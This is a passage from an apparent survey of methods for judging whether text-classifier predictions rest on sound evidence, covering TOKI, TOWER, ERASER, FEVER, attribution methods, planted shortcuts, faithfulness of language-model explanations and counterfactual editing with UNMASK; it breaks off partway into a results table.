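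In SNLI, long hypotheses were often neutral. If a classifier relied only on length, deleting any word would have about the same effect, and LIME would give all the words similar scores. The check's verdict would then depend on which words the text contained, even though no individual word had mattered.

### Keywords from the classifier under test

TOKI takes its keywords from the explanations of the same classifier it is meant to judge. Keeping only correct training predictions does not filter out shortcuts, because a shortcut produces correct predictions on the training data. The only filter against shortcuts is the comparison between each cluster and the class name. It should exclude "Posting" but would admit "Christian" when it is a poster's name, and that name would then help other words pass. Because TOKI keeps or rejects each cluster as a whole, it can also admit unsuitable words along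 with suitable ones.

TOKI may also reject a sound word because the classifier rarely used it in training. The word may then be missing from the pool, so TOKI judges it by its nearest neighbour there. That neighbour is more likely to be a non-keyword if the pool is full of header words and names. Two classifiers could therefore rely on the same word in the same post and receive different verdicts, which makes their pass rates harder to compare.

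Developers could avoid this circularity by taking keywords from a source outside the classifier, such as a list written by people who know the subject. But someone would have to write a list for every class, and it would probably omit some useful words. Taking the words from the classifier saves that work and covers the vocabulary it uses, provided that the attributions are faithful.

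## How well the automatic checks agree with people

TOWER and TOKI accept a prediction when the words that led to it are related in meaning to the class. Researchers test this rule by comparing its verdicts with human judgement, because they define a trustworthy prediction by how a person would reason. Some ask people to mark the evidence in a text without showing them a classifier's output. Others show people a classifier's explanation and ask them to assess it.

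### Words that people mark as evidence

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences, called rationales, that support the correct label.

| Dataset | Task | Average length (words and word pieces) | Agreement between people (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide what effect a medical trial reported | 4,761 | Not measured |
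| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Label a review positive or negative | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Decide whether a source supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Judge a proposed answer about a passage | 303 | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice question using common sense | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Natural language inference | 16 | 0.74 |

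The last column gives Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of words on which two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people each mark 10 words in a text of 100, and 7 of the marked words are the same. They agree on 94 words, but they would agree on about 82 if they marked words at random, so κ is 0.12 / 0.18, or about 0.67. Most of the values in the table are close to this, so people agree well but far from perfectly on what the evidence is.

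Some of these values may be too high. For the film reviews, BoolQ and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each person's marks with a majority vote that included those same marks. In the film reviews, people marked nearly all the words that the majority did, but about 31% of the words they marked had no majority support.

The instructions also affect what people mark. According to *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), the crowd workers for CoS-E had to highlight words that justified the correct answer. They were explaining an answer they already knew, and their marks don't show how any classifier reached it.

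When the label was "neutral", people annotating e-SNLI could mark words only in the hypothesis. Their marks are therefore a poor test for one of the shortcuts that Gururangan and colleagues found, which is to associate statements of purpose with "neutral". In the neutral hypothesis about the woman selling bamboo sticks, a person would probably mark the words about providing for her family, since nothing in the premise supports them. A classifier that had learned the shortcut would rely on the same words without using the premise.

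To compare an explanation with the human marks, DeYoung and colleagues divide the number of words that appear in both by the number that appear in either:

overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

They count a passage as a match if the overlap is above 0.5, which is a demanding standard. The two people in the example above share 7 of the 13 words that at least one of them marked, an overlap of 0.54. If each had marked the same number of words but they had shared only 6, the overlap would have been 0.43, and two careful readers would not have matched.

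When an explanation scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues also check whether the words people marked rank near the top, so they don't have to decide how many words belong to the explanation.

Human marks can also be incomplete. A long film review may contain a dozen sentences that show the writer's opinion, and the people who first marked these reviews did not have to find them all. A classifier that relied on an unmarked sentence would appear to disagree with people even though its evidence was sound. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected more complete marks for part of the film-review data and some of the other datasets.

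DeYoung and colleagues point out that even with complete marks, a high overlap shows only that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful.

### FEVER's rule that the evidence must be right too

The FEVER dataset makes evidence part of the score. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had people write 185,445 claims based on Wikipedia, many altered to be false or impossible to check. Other annotators labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that justified their decision.

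A system has to return evidence with its label, and a "supported" or "refuted" label counts as correct only if that evidence includes a complete set of the recorded sentences. For example, one claim was that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. One recorded sentence places the riots in Los Angeles County, and another, from a different page, calls it the most populous county. A system that returned only one of these sentences would get no credit for the label.

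The best system that Thorne and colleagues built in 2018 got 50.91% of the test claims right when they scored only the label, and 31.87% when they also required the right evidence. The system therefore gave the right label without the right evidence for about 19% of all claims, or more than a third of those it labelled correctly. These are the first results on the dataset, so we can infer little from them about what later systems can do.

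The stricter score of 31.87% is below the 33.3% that a system would get by always answering "not enough info". That answer needs no evidence, and it is the label for a third of the test claims.

Some of the 19% may be sound predictions that the scoring rejected. Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators search Wikipedia for every possible piece of evidence for 1% of the data. The regular annotators had found only 72.36% of it, though 95.42% of what they recorded was correct. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them entries from lists of his films. A system that returned one of those sentences could lose credit for a good answer. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) reports that the organisers of a later competition partly corrected this by checking evidence that the competing systems had found but the dataset lacked,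 and using it to extend the evidence in the test set.

The annotators also sometimes gave the right label on weak evidence. Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples and found the wrong label in only 4. Most of the mistakes were correct labels with insufficient evidence. The claim "Shakira is Canadian" was a difficult case. A sentence that calls her a Colombian singer seems to refute it, but people can hold two citizenships, so Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to choose "not enough info" unless they found something more explicit.

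FEVER's rule is lenient about irrelevant evidence. According to *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (2018), the official score allows up to five sentences, which only have to cover the recorded evidence. A system can therefore return one good sentence and four irrelevant ones and still get full credit. TOKI is stricter because it counts unrelated words against a prediction.

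The rule also can't show that the system used the evidence it returned. Many annotators found it hard to write negated claims without simply adding "not", and Thorne and colleagues redesigned the writing interface to discourage this. If "not" still occurred more often in refuted claims, a system could retrieve the right sentences, ignore them and answer "refuted" because of that word, and FEVER would count the answer as correct.

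### TOWER's results with planted bias and human labels

Cho and colleagues tested TOWER in two ways. In the first, which needed no human labels, they trained classifiers on data with increasing amounts of planted bias and fitted a line to TOWER's trustworthiness scores. The scores fell as the bias rose, as they should if the classifiers were relying on the planted patterns. However, Cho and colleagues also used biased classifiers to choose TOWER's settings, so the fall may partly reflect that choice.

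A falling average is also weak evidence that a check can judge single predictions. Suppose a check wrongly flags 5% of trustworthy predictions and catches only 15% of untrustworthy ones. If the share of a classifier's predictions that are untrustworthy rises from 0% to 50%, the share that pass the check falls from 95% to 90%. The average falls as it should, even though the check misses 85% of untrustworthy predictions.

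The second test used 328 predictions that people had labelled, of which only 21 were untrustworthy. TOWER did poorly, with a recall (the share of untrustworthy predictions it caught) of 0.48 and a precision (the share of its warnings that were right) of 0.14. That means about 10 correct warnings and 60 wrong ones.

Cho and colleagues say that TOWER wrongly labelled 60 predictions trustworthy. That can't be right, because only 21 predictions were untrustworthy. The precision and recall suggest that the description swaps the two labels, and that the 60 were trustworthy predictions that TOWER labelled untrustworthy.

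TOWER still did better than chance. Flagging 70 of the 328 predictions at random would have produced only four or five correct warnings. But a reviewer would have to read about seven flagged predictions to find each untrustworthy one, and TOWER would miss half of the untrustworthy predictions.

### How the TOKI benchmark got its labels

Tung and colleagues tested TOKI on the same five collections that they used to test confidence. Together these contain 8,086 correct predictions, 1,154 of them labelled untrustworthy. The labels come from four kinds of human judgement:

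- Crowd workers tried to guess the class from an explanation. If the words point to the predicted class, a person should be able to name it.
- People marked the evidence in a text, and the prediction counts as trustworthy if the explanation's overlap with their marks is at least 0.5.
- People rated explanations for the classification of software issue reports, which describe problems or request changes.
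- Tung and colleagues labelled the remaining explanations directly.

Each method has a different weakness. With only two classes, a crowd worker who learns nothing from the explanation will guess correctly half the time. A single word can change the label of an explanation near the 0.5 limit. Direct labels avoid both problems, but the people who gave them also designed TOKI, so they may have applied the idea of relatedness that TOKI uses.

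Untrustworthy predictions are far more common in CAMS, the collection of mental-health posts, than among the issue reports. Some of this difference may come from how people produced the labels, so we can't safely conclude that the CAMS classifier based its predictions on worse evidence.

All of these labels depend on an explanation, as Tung and colleagues acknowledge in saying that the labels measure plausibility. If a different attribution method had picked out other words for the same prediction, people might have labeled it differently, even though the classifier would have done the same thing. The benchmark can therefore show whether TOKI's assessments of word lists match people's, but not whether the lists are faithful.

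### Accuracy when untrustworthy predictions are rare

TOKI's accuracy with LIME explanations was 0.958 on the issue reports and 0.922 on the part that Tung and colleagues labelled themselves. Most of the predictions in both parts are trustworthy, so a program that always answered "trustworthy" would do at least as well, scoring 0.980 on the issue reports and 0.922 on the other part.

A short calculation explains how this can happen. Let *U* be the number of untrustworthy predictions. The program that always answers "trustworthy" makes *U* errors. A check that gives *a* correct warnings and *b* false ones makes

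(*U* − *a*) + *b*

errors, because it misses *U* − *a* untrustworthy predictions and wrongly rejects *b* trustworthy ones. It makes fewer errors than the program only if *a* is greater than *b*, so more than half of its warnings have to be right.

The published rates imply that about 28% of TOKI's warnings were right on the issue reports, 50% on the authors' set and 89% on CAMS. TOKI was therefore less accurate than the constant answer on the issue reports, equally accurate on the authors' set and more accurate on CAMS.

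However, accuracy is a misleading measure of how useful the warnings are. The program that always answers "trustworthy" is more accurate than TOKI but finds no untrustworthy predictions. TOKI's accuracy and the 28% figure imply that it raised about 111 warnings on the 2,232 issue-report predictions, of which about 31 were right. A reviewer who read only those 111 predictions would find roughly two-thirds of the 45 untrustworthy ones. A random sample of 111 predictions would contain about two.

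The share of untrustworthy predictions in each part is a useful baseline for the share of correct warnings, because random warnings would be correct that often.

| Part of the benchmark | Untrustworthy predictions | TOKI's warnings that were right | Improvement over random warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue reports | 2% | 28% | About 14 times |
| Authors' own set | 8% | 50% | About 6 times |
| CAMS | 38% | 89% | About 2.3 times |

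The order is reversed in the last column. TOKI's warnings were most often right on CAMS, where untrustworthy predictions were common, but they narrowed a reviewer's search most on the issue reports.

The difference between 28% and 89% therefore doesn't show that TOKI judges mental-health posts better. On the issue reports, it caught about 69% of the untrustworthy predictions and wrongly flagged about 3.7% of the trustworthy ones. If those two rates stayed the same and 38% of the predictions were untrustworthy, as in CAMS, then

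(0.69 × 0.38) / (0.69 × 0.38 + 0.037 × 0.62) ≈ 0.92,

so about 92% of the warnings would be right. The rarity of untrustworthy issue-report predictions is enough to explain the low figure.

A developer who wants to use TOKI would need to know how common untrustworthy predictions are in their own data. About 14% of predictions in the whole benchmark are untrustworthy, but this isn't a typical rate, because it depends on how many examples Tung and colleagues took from each source.

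Human labels of untrustworthy predictions are also less dependable because such predictions are rare. If people wrongly called 1% of the sound issue-report predictions untrustworthy, they would create about 22 mistaken labels, nearly half of the 45 untrustworthy labels in the benchmark. Some of TOKI's apparent errors could then be errors in the labels. The authors' own set has only 19 untrustworthy predictions, so each one that TOKI detects or misses changes its recall by about five percentage points.

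### Comparing TOKI with confidence

TOKI's competitor in these tests was a simple check that accepts a prediction when the classifier's confidence is high enough. Accuracy is a poor basis for this comparison, for the same reason as before. Tung and colleagues also report the G-mean, which combines a check's sensitivity, the share of trustworthy predictions it passes, with its specificity, the share of untrustworthy ones it catches:

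G-mean = √(sensitivity × specificity).

A program that always answers "trustworthy" has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its G-mean is 0 even when untrustworthy cases are rare.

On the issue reports, TOKI's sensitivity was about 0.96 and its specificity about 0.69, for a G-mean of roughly 0.8. The paper prints a G-mean of 0.312 for the confidence check, but the check's sensitivity and specificity give 0.438. TOKI is clearly better by this measure either way, but the correction reduces its lead from more than two and a half times the confidence check's G-mean to less than twice.

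Tung and colleagues claim in their abstract that TOKI achieves 142% higher accuracy than the confidence check, but the accuracy figures in their paper do not support this. TOKI scored 0.958 on the issue reports, so the confidence check would need an accuracy of about 0.40 there. A gain of that size is easier to get with a measure such as the G-mean, on which a weak check can score very low even when most of its verdicts are correct.

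## Whether an explanation shows what the classifier used

TOKI evaluates a list of words, so its result can be no more reliable than the list. A list that does not show what the classifier used can hide a shortcut or make a sound prediction look unsound, and it would mislead a human reader in the same way.

Tung and colleagues show a negative Amazon review that contains "too slow", "rough patch" and "give up". A BERT classifier labelled it correctly with high confidence, but LIME's top words included "back", "the", "anything" and "through". The list alone can't show whether the classifier ignored these phrases or LIME failed to report them. But the label changed to positive when some of the listed words were missing, which suggests that LIME was at least partly right.

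Attribution methods can also disagree about the same text. One negative film review in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* ends "If so, then God bless Steve Hawkes". LIME scored "then" highest, while another method scored "bless" highest.

### Word omission and gradients

Tung and colleagues ran TOKI with LIME and with two simpler methods. Word omission deletes one word *w* at a time and measures how far the probability of the predicted class *c* falls:

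*o*(*w*) = *f*(*x*)𝑐 − *f*(*x* without *w*)𝑐.

The invented classifier from the discussion of negation gave "negative" a probability of 0.90 for "not" and "good" together, 0.10 for "good" only and 0.60 for "not" only. Omission gives "not" a score of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 and "good" a score of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. LIME's scores for the same text were 0.45 for "not" and −0.05 for "good", so "good" counted for the label under omission but against it under LIME.

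Omission and LIME can give a word different scores even when both are calculated correctly. Omission measures the effect of deleting a word from the full text, while LIME also uses texts in which other words are missing. Omission can miss the importance of words that duplicate each other. If a review contains both "boring" and "dull" and either is enough for the label, deleting one changes almost nothing, so both words score close to zero.

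Gradient attribution, like the importance scores in GPS, measures the effect of tiny changes to the numbers that represent a word, rather than the effect of deleting the word. It then reduces the gradient for each word to one score, for example by taking its length or the average of its values. This is fast, but sensitivity to tiny changes in a word is not quite the same as the word's contribution to the label.

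On a laptop, TOKI took about 62 hours to judge 1,945 predictions with LIME, 9 hours with omission and 52 minutes with gradients.

### TOKI's results with each method

Tung and colleagues compared the methods on three parts of their benchmark: Dong's data (film reviews and newsgroup posts), the mental-health posts in CAMS, and the hate-speech collection HateXplain. The table gives the G-mean, which combines sensitivity and specificity.

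| Check | Dong's data | CAMS | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOKI with LIME | 0.789 | 0.854 | 0.797 |
| TOKI with omission | 0.612 | 0.733 | 0.697 |
| TOKI with gradients | 0.587 | 0.599 | 0.550 |
| Confidence alone | 0.533 | 0.631 | 0.624 |

TOKI agreed best with the human-derived labels when it used LIME. With gradients, it did worse than the simple confidence check on CAMS and HateXplain, so its advantage over confidence depends on the attribution method. The gradient result for HateXplain needs some caution because the paper reports an accuracy of 0.684, but the sensitivity and specificity behind the G-mean imply about 0.42.

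Since the benchmark's labels measure plausibility, these scores can't show which method is most faithful. The labels for CAMS and HateXplain also depend on a model explanation. If those explanations came from LIME, TOKI had an advantage with LIME because it judged the same words that determined the labels. If each method had its own labels, scores in different columns aren't directly comparable. A method could also raise TOKI's score by listing words that are easy to judge, whether or not they mattered to the classifier.

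### Planted shortcuts in text

Researchers can test faithfulness more directly if they already know what a classifier relies on. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, arranged this by planting the shortcut themselves. They used short film-review texts, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments marked as toxic or not. For each collection, they worked as follows:

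1. Invent tokens (word-like symbols) that occur nowhere in the collection, such as "#0" and "#1".
2. Insert them into copies of some texts, label each copy by a fixed rule about the tokens, and add the copies to the training data, which grows by 20%.
3. Train one classifier on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
4. Run both on test texts whose labels depend only on the tokens.

The classifiers with the planted shortcut got at least 99.7% of these test texts right. The others got 50%, which is chance, so only the tokens could have revealed the labels. On ordinary test data, the shortcut lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 percentage points or less, so a developer would hardly have noticed it there.

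Bastings and colleagues used three rules: a single token determined the label, a token counted only when another special token was present, or the order of two tokens determined the label. The two-token rules resemble real shortcuts. For example, BERT classifiers of film reviews learn to rely on phrases such as "3 out of 10", in which "3" alone means little.

They then checked whether each attribution method ranked the planted tokens highest. For a shortcut with two tokens, the score is the fraction of those tokens that the method ranks in the top two, so a method that ranks only one of them there gets 0.5. The table gives the range of scores across the three collections for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text word by word. Integrated gradients, the last method in the table, averages the gradient over a series of steps from a blank input to the real one.

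| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| LIME with 3,000 copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |
| Gradient multiplied by the word's own numbers | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, with placeholder words as the blank input | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |

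No method was reliable across all models and shortcuts. Gradient length found almost every planted token in BERT but only about half of them in the LSTM when the shortcut had two tokens. LIME was nearly perfect on single tokens in both models, but with two tokens in BERT it missed between 12% and 41% of them, so testing it only on single tokens would have led a developer to expect much better results.

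Details of the calculation also mattered. Averaging the values in the gradient, instead of taking its length, reduced the scores for BERT from nearly 1 to between 0.34 and 0.46. Starting from the probability *p* instead of the raw output made no real difference to plain gradients, because this multiplies every word's gradient in a text by the same factor, *p*(1 − *p*), which doesn't change the ranking of the words.

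The methods disagree on ordinary texts too. In one film-review sentence, the length of the gradient gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it one in between. Someone who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names could find support for or against that suspicion, depending on the method.

These results seem to conflict with TOKI's. TOKI's agreement with people was lowest when it used gradients, although the CAMS and HateXplain classifiers are both versions of BERT, the model in which gradient length was best at finding planted tokens. The two studies may have reduced the gradient to a score in different ways, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But they show that a method's agreement with people is a poor guide to whether it finds what the classifier used.

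Planted tokens are probably easier to find than real shortcuts. "#0" determines the label by itself, but "Posting" usually appears alongside words about religion that also affect the prediction, so an attribution method has to divide the credit among them. Bastings and colleagues tested only shortcuts made of words, and their scores come from a single training run.

### False alarms and unknown shortcuts

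A planted shortcut is easy to look for because the researcher knows what it is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations also help someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

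To test whether a model used the planted signal, the researchers added the signal to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as relying on the signal if more than 85% of these images moved to the signal's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal.

The researchers compared heatmaps, which are attributions for the parts of an image, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. For the hand X-rays with a tag, the ideal heatmap for a model that used the tag as a shortcut would highlight only the tag. The real heatmaps for such a model scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against this ideal, depending on the attribution method. Heatmaps for a normal model that ignored the tag still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A reviewer could therefore blame the tag for a prediction that did not depend on it. With the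 blurred background, the methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two kinds of model on images without the planted signal, since a user who doesn't know the shortcut may have only such images. They concluded that the heatmaps did not clearly reveal the shortcut. This matters much more for judging a whole model than for judging one prediction, because a model with a shortcut may well use sound evidence when the shortcut is absent, and it is then correct for a check to pass the prediction. The false alarms are a more serious problem for a check like TOKI.

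### Whether people notice a bad model

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate a dog-breed classifier from 1 (definitely would not recommend it) to 5 (definitely would). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| What people saw | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
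|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the shortcut model. Those scores measure how much a model depends on a concept that somebody chose in advance, such as "stripes", so they work only if that person chose the right one.

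The heatmaps helped somewhat. People who saw them rated the shortcut model one point lower than the normal one, whereas people who saw only predictions did not rate it any lower. But a median rating of 3 is neutral, and a developer who got that response might still release the model.

Explanations worked better in Ribeiro and colleagues' study of wolves and huskies, but the snow behind every wolf was easy to notice. Header words such as "Posting" are also easy to notice, whereas shortcuts based on a text's length or on overlap between sentences are harder to notice, like the blurred background.

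### The case for attributions

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the measures used by Adebayo and colleagues are hard to interpret. They applied the measures to two heatmap methods they had constructed, one ideal and one that produced only random noise. On the test for a known shortcut, the ideal method scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965. Because this measure hardly distinguishes a perfect explanation from noise, its results are weak evidence against real explanations.

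One study proposed training a second program to tell, from an explanation alone, whether it came from a shortcut model or a normal one. For each planted signal, the researchers trained 100 models of each kind to recognise simple shapes. They trained the program on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on those from the other 30. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. With heatmaps, the program's accuracy was 0.72 to 0.83 on one image collection and 0.99 to 1.00 on the other.

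The program did almost as well on images from the second collection that contained no planted signal and belonged to an unaffected class. People could see nothing suspicious in those heatmaps. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations contain a lot of information about shortcuts that users fail to notice.

This is a good reply to the claim that attributions are uninformative, but it doesn't give a developer a working detector, because the program was trained on 70 models that had the same planted shortcut as the ones it was tested on. A developer with a single classifier and an unknown shortcut has no such models to train on.

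As a more practical defence, Bastings and colleagues suggest planting a shortcut of the suspected type in a similar model and choosing the explanation method that finds it best, rather than using one method for all models. The choice is then based on evidence about that kind of model, though it still depends on guessing the type of shortcut correctly.

### Reasons stated by language models

A language model that classifies texts can also give reasons in words. Such reasons are easier to read than word scores, but the model generates them as it does any other text, and they may not describe how it reached the label. They would pass a check of whether they relate to the label especially easily, because a model prompted to justify "negative" will probably mention something negative in the text.

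Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, scored the plausibility and faithfulness of such reasons separately. Six language models answered medical questions from two collections, QPain and PubMedQA, and explained their answers. The plausibility score *P* combines similarity to an expert's explanation with consistency across repeated and reworded questions. The faithfulness score *F* draws on tests such as these:

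- Another model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer, and the original model should change its answer to match.
- The model names five important keywords. When the researchers remove them from the question, the model should admit that it lacks the information to answer.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of plausibility (*P*) and faithfulness (*F*), 2*PF* / (*P* + *F*), which stays low if either is low. On QPain, the medical model Biomistral scored 0.766 for plausibility and 0.236 for faithfulness. Its overall score was 0.361, whereas an ordinary average would have been 0.501. Llama 3 scored almost the same for plausibility (0.764) but much higher for faithfulness (0.585). Gemma had the highest plausibility on QPain, 0.794, but its faithfulness was only 0.234, compared with 0.645 on PubMedQA.

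Plausibility was therefore a poor guide to faithfulness, but the scores have weaknesses. Consistency makes up half of the plausibility score, and every model got at least 0.96 for it, so Biomistral scored 0.766 for plausibility despite scoring only 0.539 for similarity to the expert's explanation. The rewriting test measures whether a model follows an explanation that someone else has altered, not whether its own explanation described how it reached the first answer. The keyword test measures this more directly, but a model that often answers "unknown" can do well on it by accident, as Shailya and colleagues noticed with Meditron, another medical model.

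Another approach is to compare the stated reasons with attributions. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) does this with SHAP, an attribution method, for models that make financial predictions from tables. If the reasons and attributions disagreed, the result would be hard to interpret, because either could be wrong.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) avoids this problem by testing whether a model's stated reasons help predict its answers. A second model predicts the first model's answers to related inputs, with and without its explanation. If the explanation describes what the first model relied on, the predictions should improve. They improved for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

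A normalised score adjusts for how much accuracy could have improved. If the second model were right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the explanations would have corrected 6 of every 20 errors, or 30%. The actual normalised gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Stated reasons therefore contain information about how a model decides, but most of the errors remained even with the best explanations. An average gain also can't show whether the reason given for a particular label is accurate, which a trustworthiness check must establish.

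Larger models did not consistently give more informative reasons. The gain rose with size across six Qwen 3 models, but proprietary models showed no clear trend.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit the reasons a language model states for its answers. A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and removing a comma can change its output. Asking for an explanation can also make its answers less accurate. If the answer changes after a word is edited, the word may have mattered, or the model may have been unstable. To distinguish the two, a test would need repeated runs and, for comparison, edits that shouldn't affect the answer.

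## Testing reliance by editing the text

A reviewer who suspects a particular shortcut can test for it without an explanation of the classifier's prediction, by rewriting the text to remove the shortcut while keeping the true label, then running the classifier again. If the newsgroup classifier becomes much less sure of "Atheism" when the line with "Posting" is removed, that line contributed to the prediction. Word omission is similar but only deletes single words, without a check that the label still fits the remaining text. A rewrite can also change properties that don't depend on any single word, such as length or the overlap between two sentences.

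The opposite kind of edit changes the true label and leaves everything else alone, including any shortcuts. A classifier that relies on sound evidence should then change its prediction.

### Edits written by people

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of about 2,500 IMDB film reviews. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed the "worst" scene in a sports film to the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

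The instructions reflect a causal definition of a shortcut, in which a feature is spurious if changing it would not affect whether the label applies. Simple classifiers trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Such words express no opinion, so the workers left them in place, and the words appeared with the opposite labels in the revised reviews.

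The table shows the accuracy of BERT and of a support vector machine (SVM), which here adds up a weight for each word.

| Training data | SVM, original reviews | SVM, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original reviews | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised reviews | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

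After training on the original reviews, the SVM did no better than chance on the revised ones, while BERT lost only about five points. Some of the SVM's loss may come from the workers' style, since they often put praise in quotation marks to make it sarcastic. Training on both sets helped because "horror" then appeared about equally often with each label.

Kaushik and colleagues also had workers rewrite the premises of SNLI pairs without changing the hypotheses. On these pairs, the accuracy of a hypothesis-only classifier fell from 69.0% to 15.4%. Its input was unchanged, so it repeated its old answers even though the correct labels had changed, and it could be right only where it had been wrong before. BERT received both sentences and had been trained on all 500,000 SNLI pairs, but its accuracy still fell from 90.4% to 54.3%.

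People rarely agree on the smallest edit that changes a label. When two workers revised the same film review, their changes overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% in the longest reviews. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) adds that workers may change only a few of the features that matter, which limits what a classifier can learn from their edits.

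In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts edit the texts and used the edited versions for testing instead of training. A contrast set consists of one or more small edits of the same test text, most of which change its label. A model is consistent on the set only if it labels the original and every edited version correctly.

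On IMDB, BERT labelled 93.8% of the original reviews and 84.2% of the edited ones correctly, and it labelled every review correctly in 77.8% of the sets. So about one in six of the reviews it had labelled correctly were mislabelled after editing, and these made up nearly all its errors on edited reviews. The researchers scored 94.3% on a sample of originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so the edits had not made the task noticeably harder for people.

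Gardner and colleagues describe adversarial examples as almost the methodological opposite of contrast sets, because an attack is meant to preserve the true label, while most edits in a contrast set change it.

Contrast sets can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because a model that passes might still fail on an edit that nobody wrote. A failure also doesn't show what the model relied on instead. To find that out, someone has to name a feature and remove it.

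### How UNMASK finds and tests a shortcut

UNMASK, the system from Ravuru and Srivastava, automates both the naming and the removal. It works as follows:

1. **Propose rules.** The language model GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. **Check the rules.** A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each rule does what its description claims. GPT-4o rewrites faulty rules, and a program merges near-duplicates.
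3. **Filter by statistics.** The rules run on 5,000 training texts, divided into two parts. A rule survives if it has a significant association with a label in both parts. The ten best survivors go forward, ranked by the strength of the association, how common the feature is and how well it predicts the label.
4. **Look for telling errors.** UNMASK takes texts that have the feature but not the associated label. The rule survives if the classifier wrongly predicts that label more often for these texts than when the feature is absent.
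5. **Edit the texts.** GPT-4o removes the feature while trying to keep the true label. The rule confirms that the feature is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without knowing the intended answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again, up to a limit.
6. **Measure the effect.** The classifier processes both versions of each text, and UNMASK compares the probabilities.

The third step measures association by the odds ratio. If a share *p* of the texts with the feature have the label, and a share *q* of those without it do, then

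OR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [*q* / (1 − *q*)].

With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.25, the odds are 1 and 1/3, so the ratio is 3. UNMASK requires at least 1.5.

For the last step, let *y* be the label associated with the feature, *xⱼ* an original text and *xⱼ′* its edited version. The shift is

Δ*pⱼ* = *p*(*y* | *xⱼ′*) − *p*(*y* | *xⱼ*).

(The paper's printed formula has the edited text in both terms, so it would always give zero, but the paper's results only make sense with the formula given here.) UNMASK concludes that the classifier uses the feature if the mean shift over *n* texts is below −0.03 and a paired *t*-test gives a *p*-value below 0.01. The test statistic is the mean shift divided by *s* / √*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the shifts.

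One original pair has a premise about pagoda-shaped temples in Nepal and the hypothesis that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take this form because "no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o reworded the hypothesis so that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown". It also removed "all" from the premise. The pair is still a contradiction, but four of UNMASK's rules no longer apply to it.

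### Correlation and use in natural language inference

GPT-4o proposed 625 rules for MultiNLI, and 172 of them reached the statistical filter. Ravuru and Srivastava tested the final ten on BERT and RoBERTa, training each model three times. UNMASK confirmed nine features for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows six of the ten, with the mean shift for BERT in percentage points.

| Feature | Associated label | Odds ratio | Mean shift | Confirmed for |
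|---|---|---|---|---|
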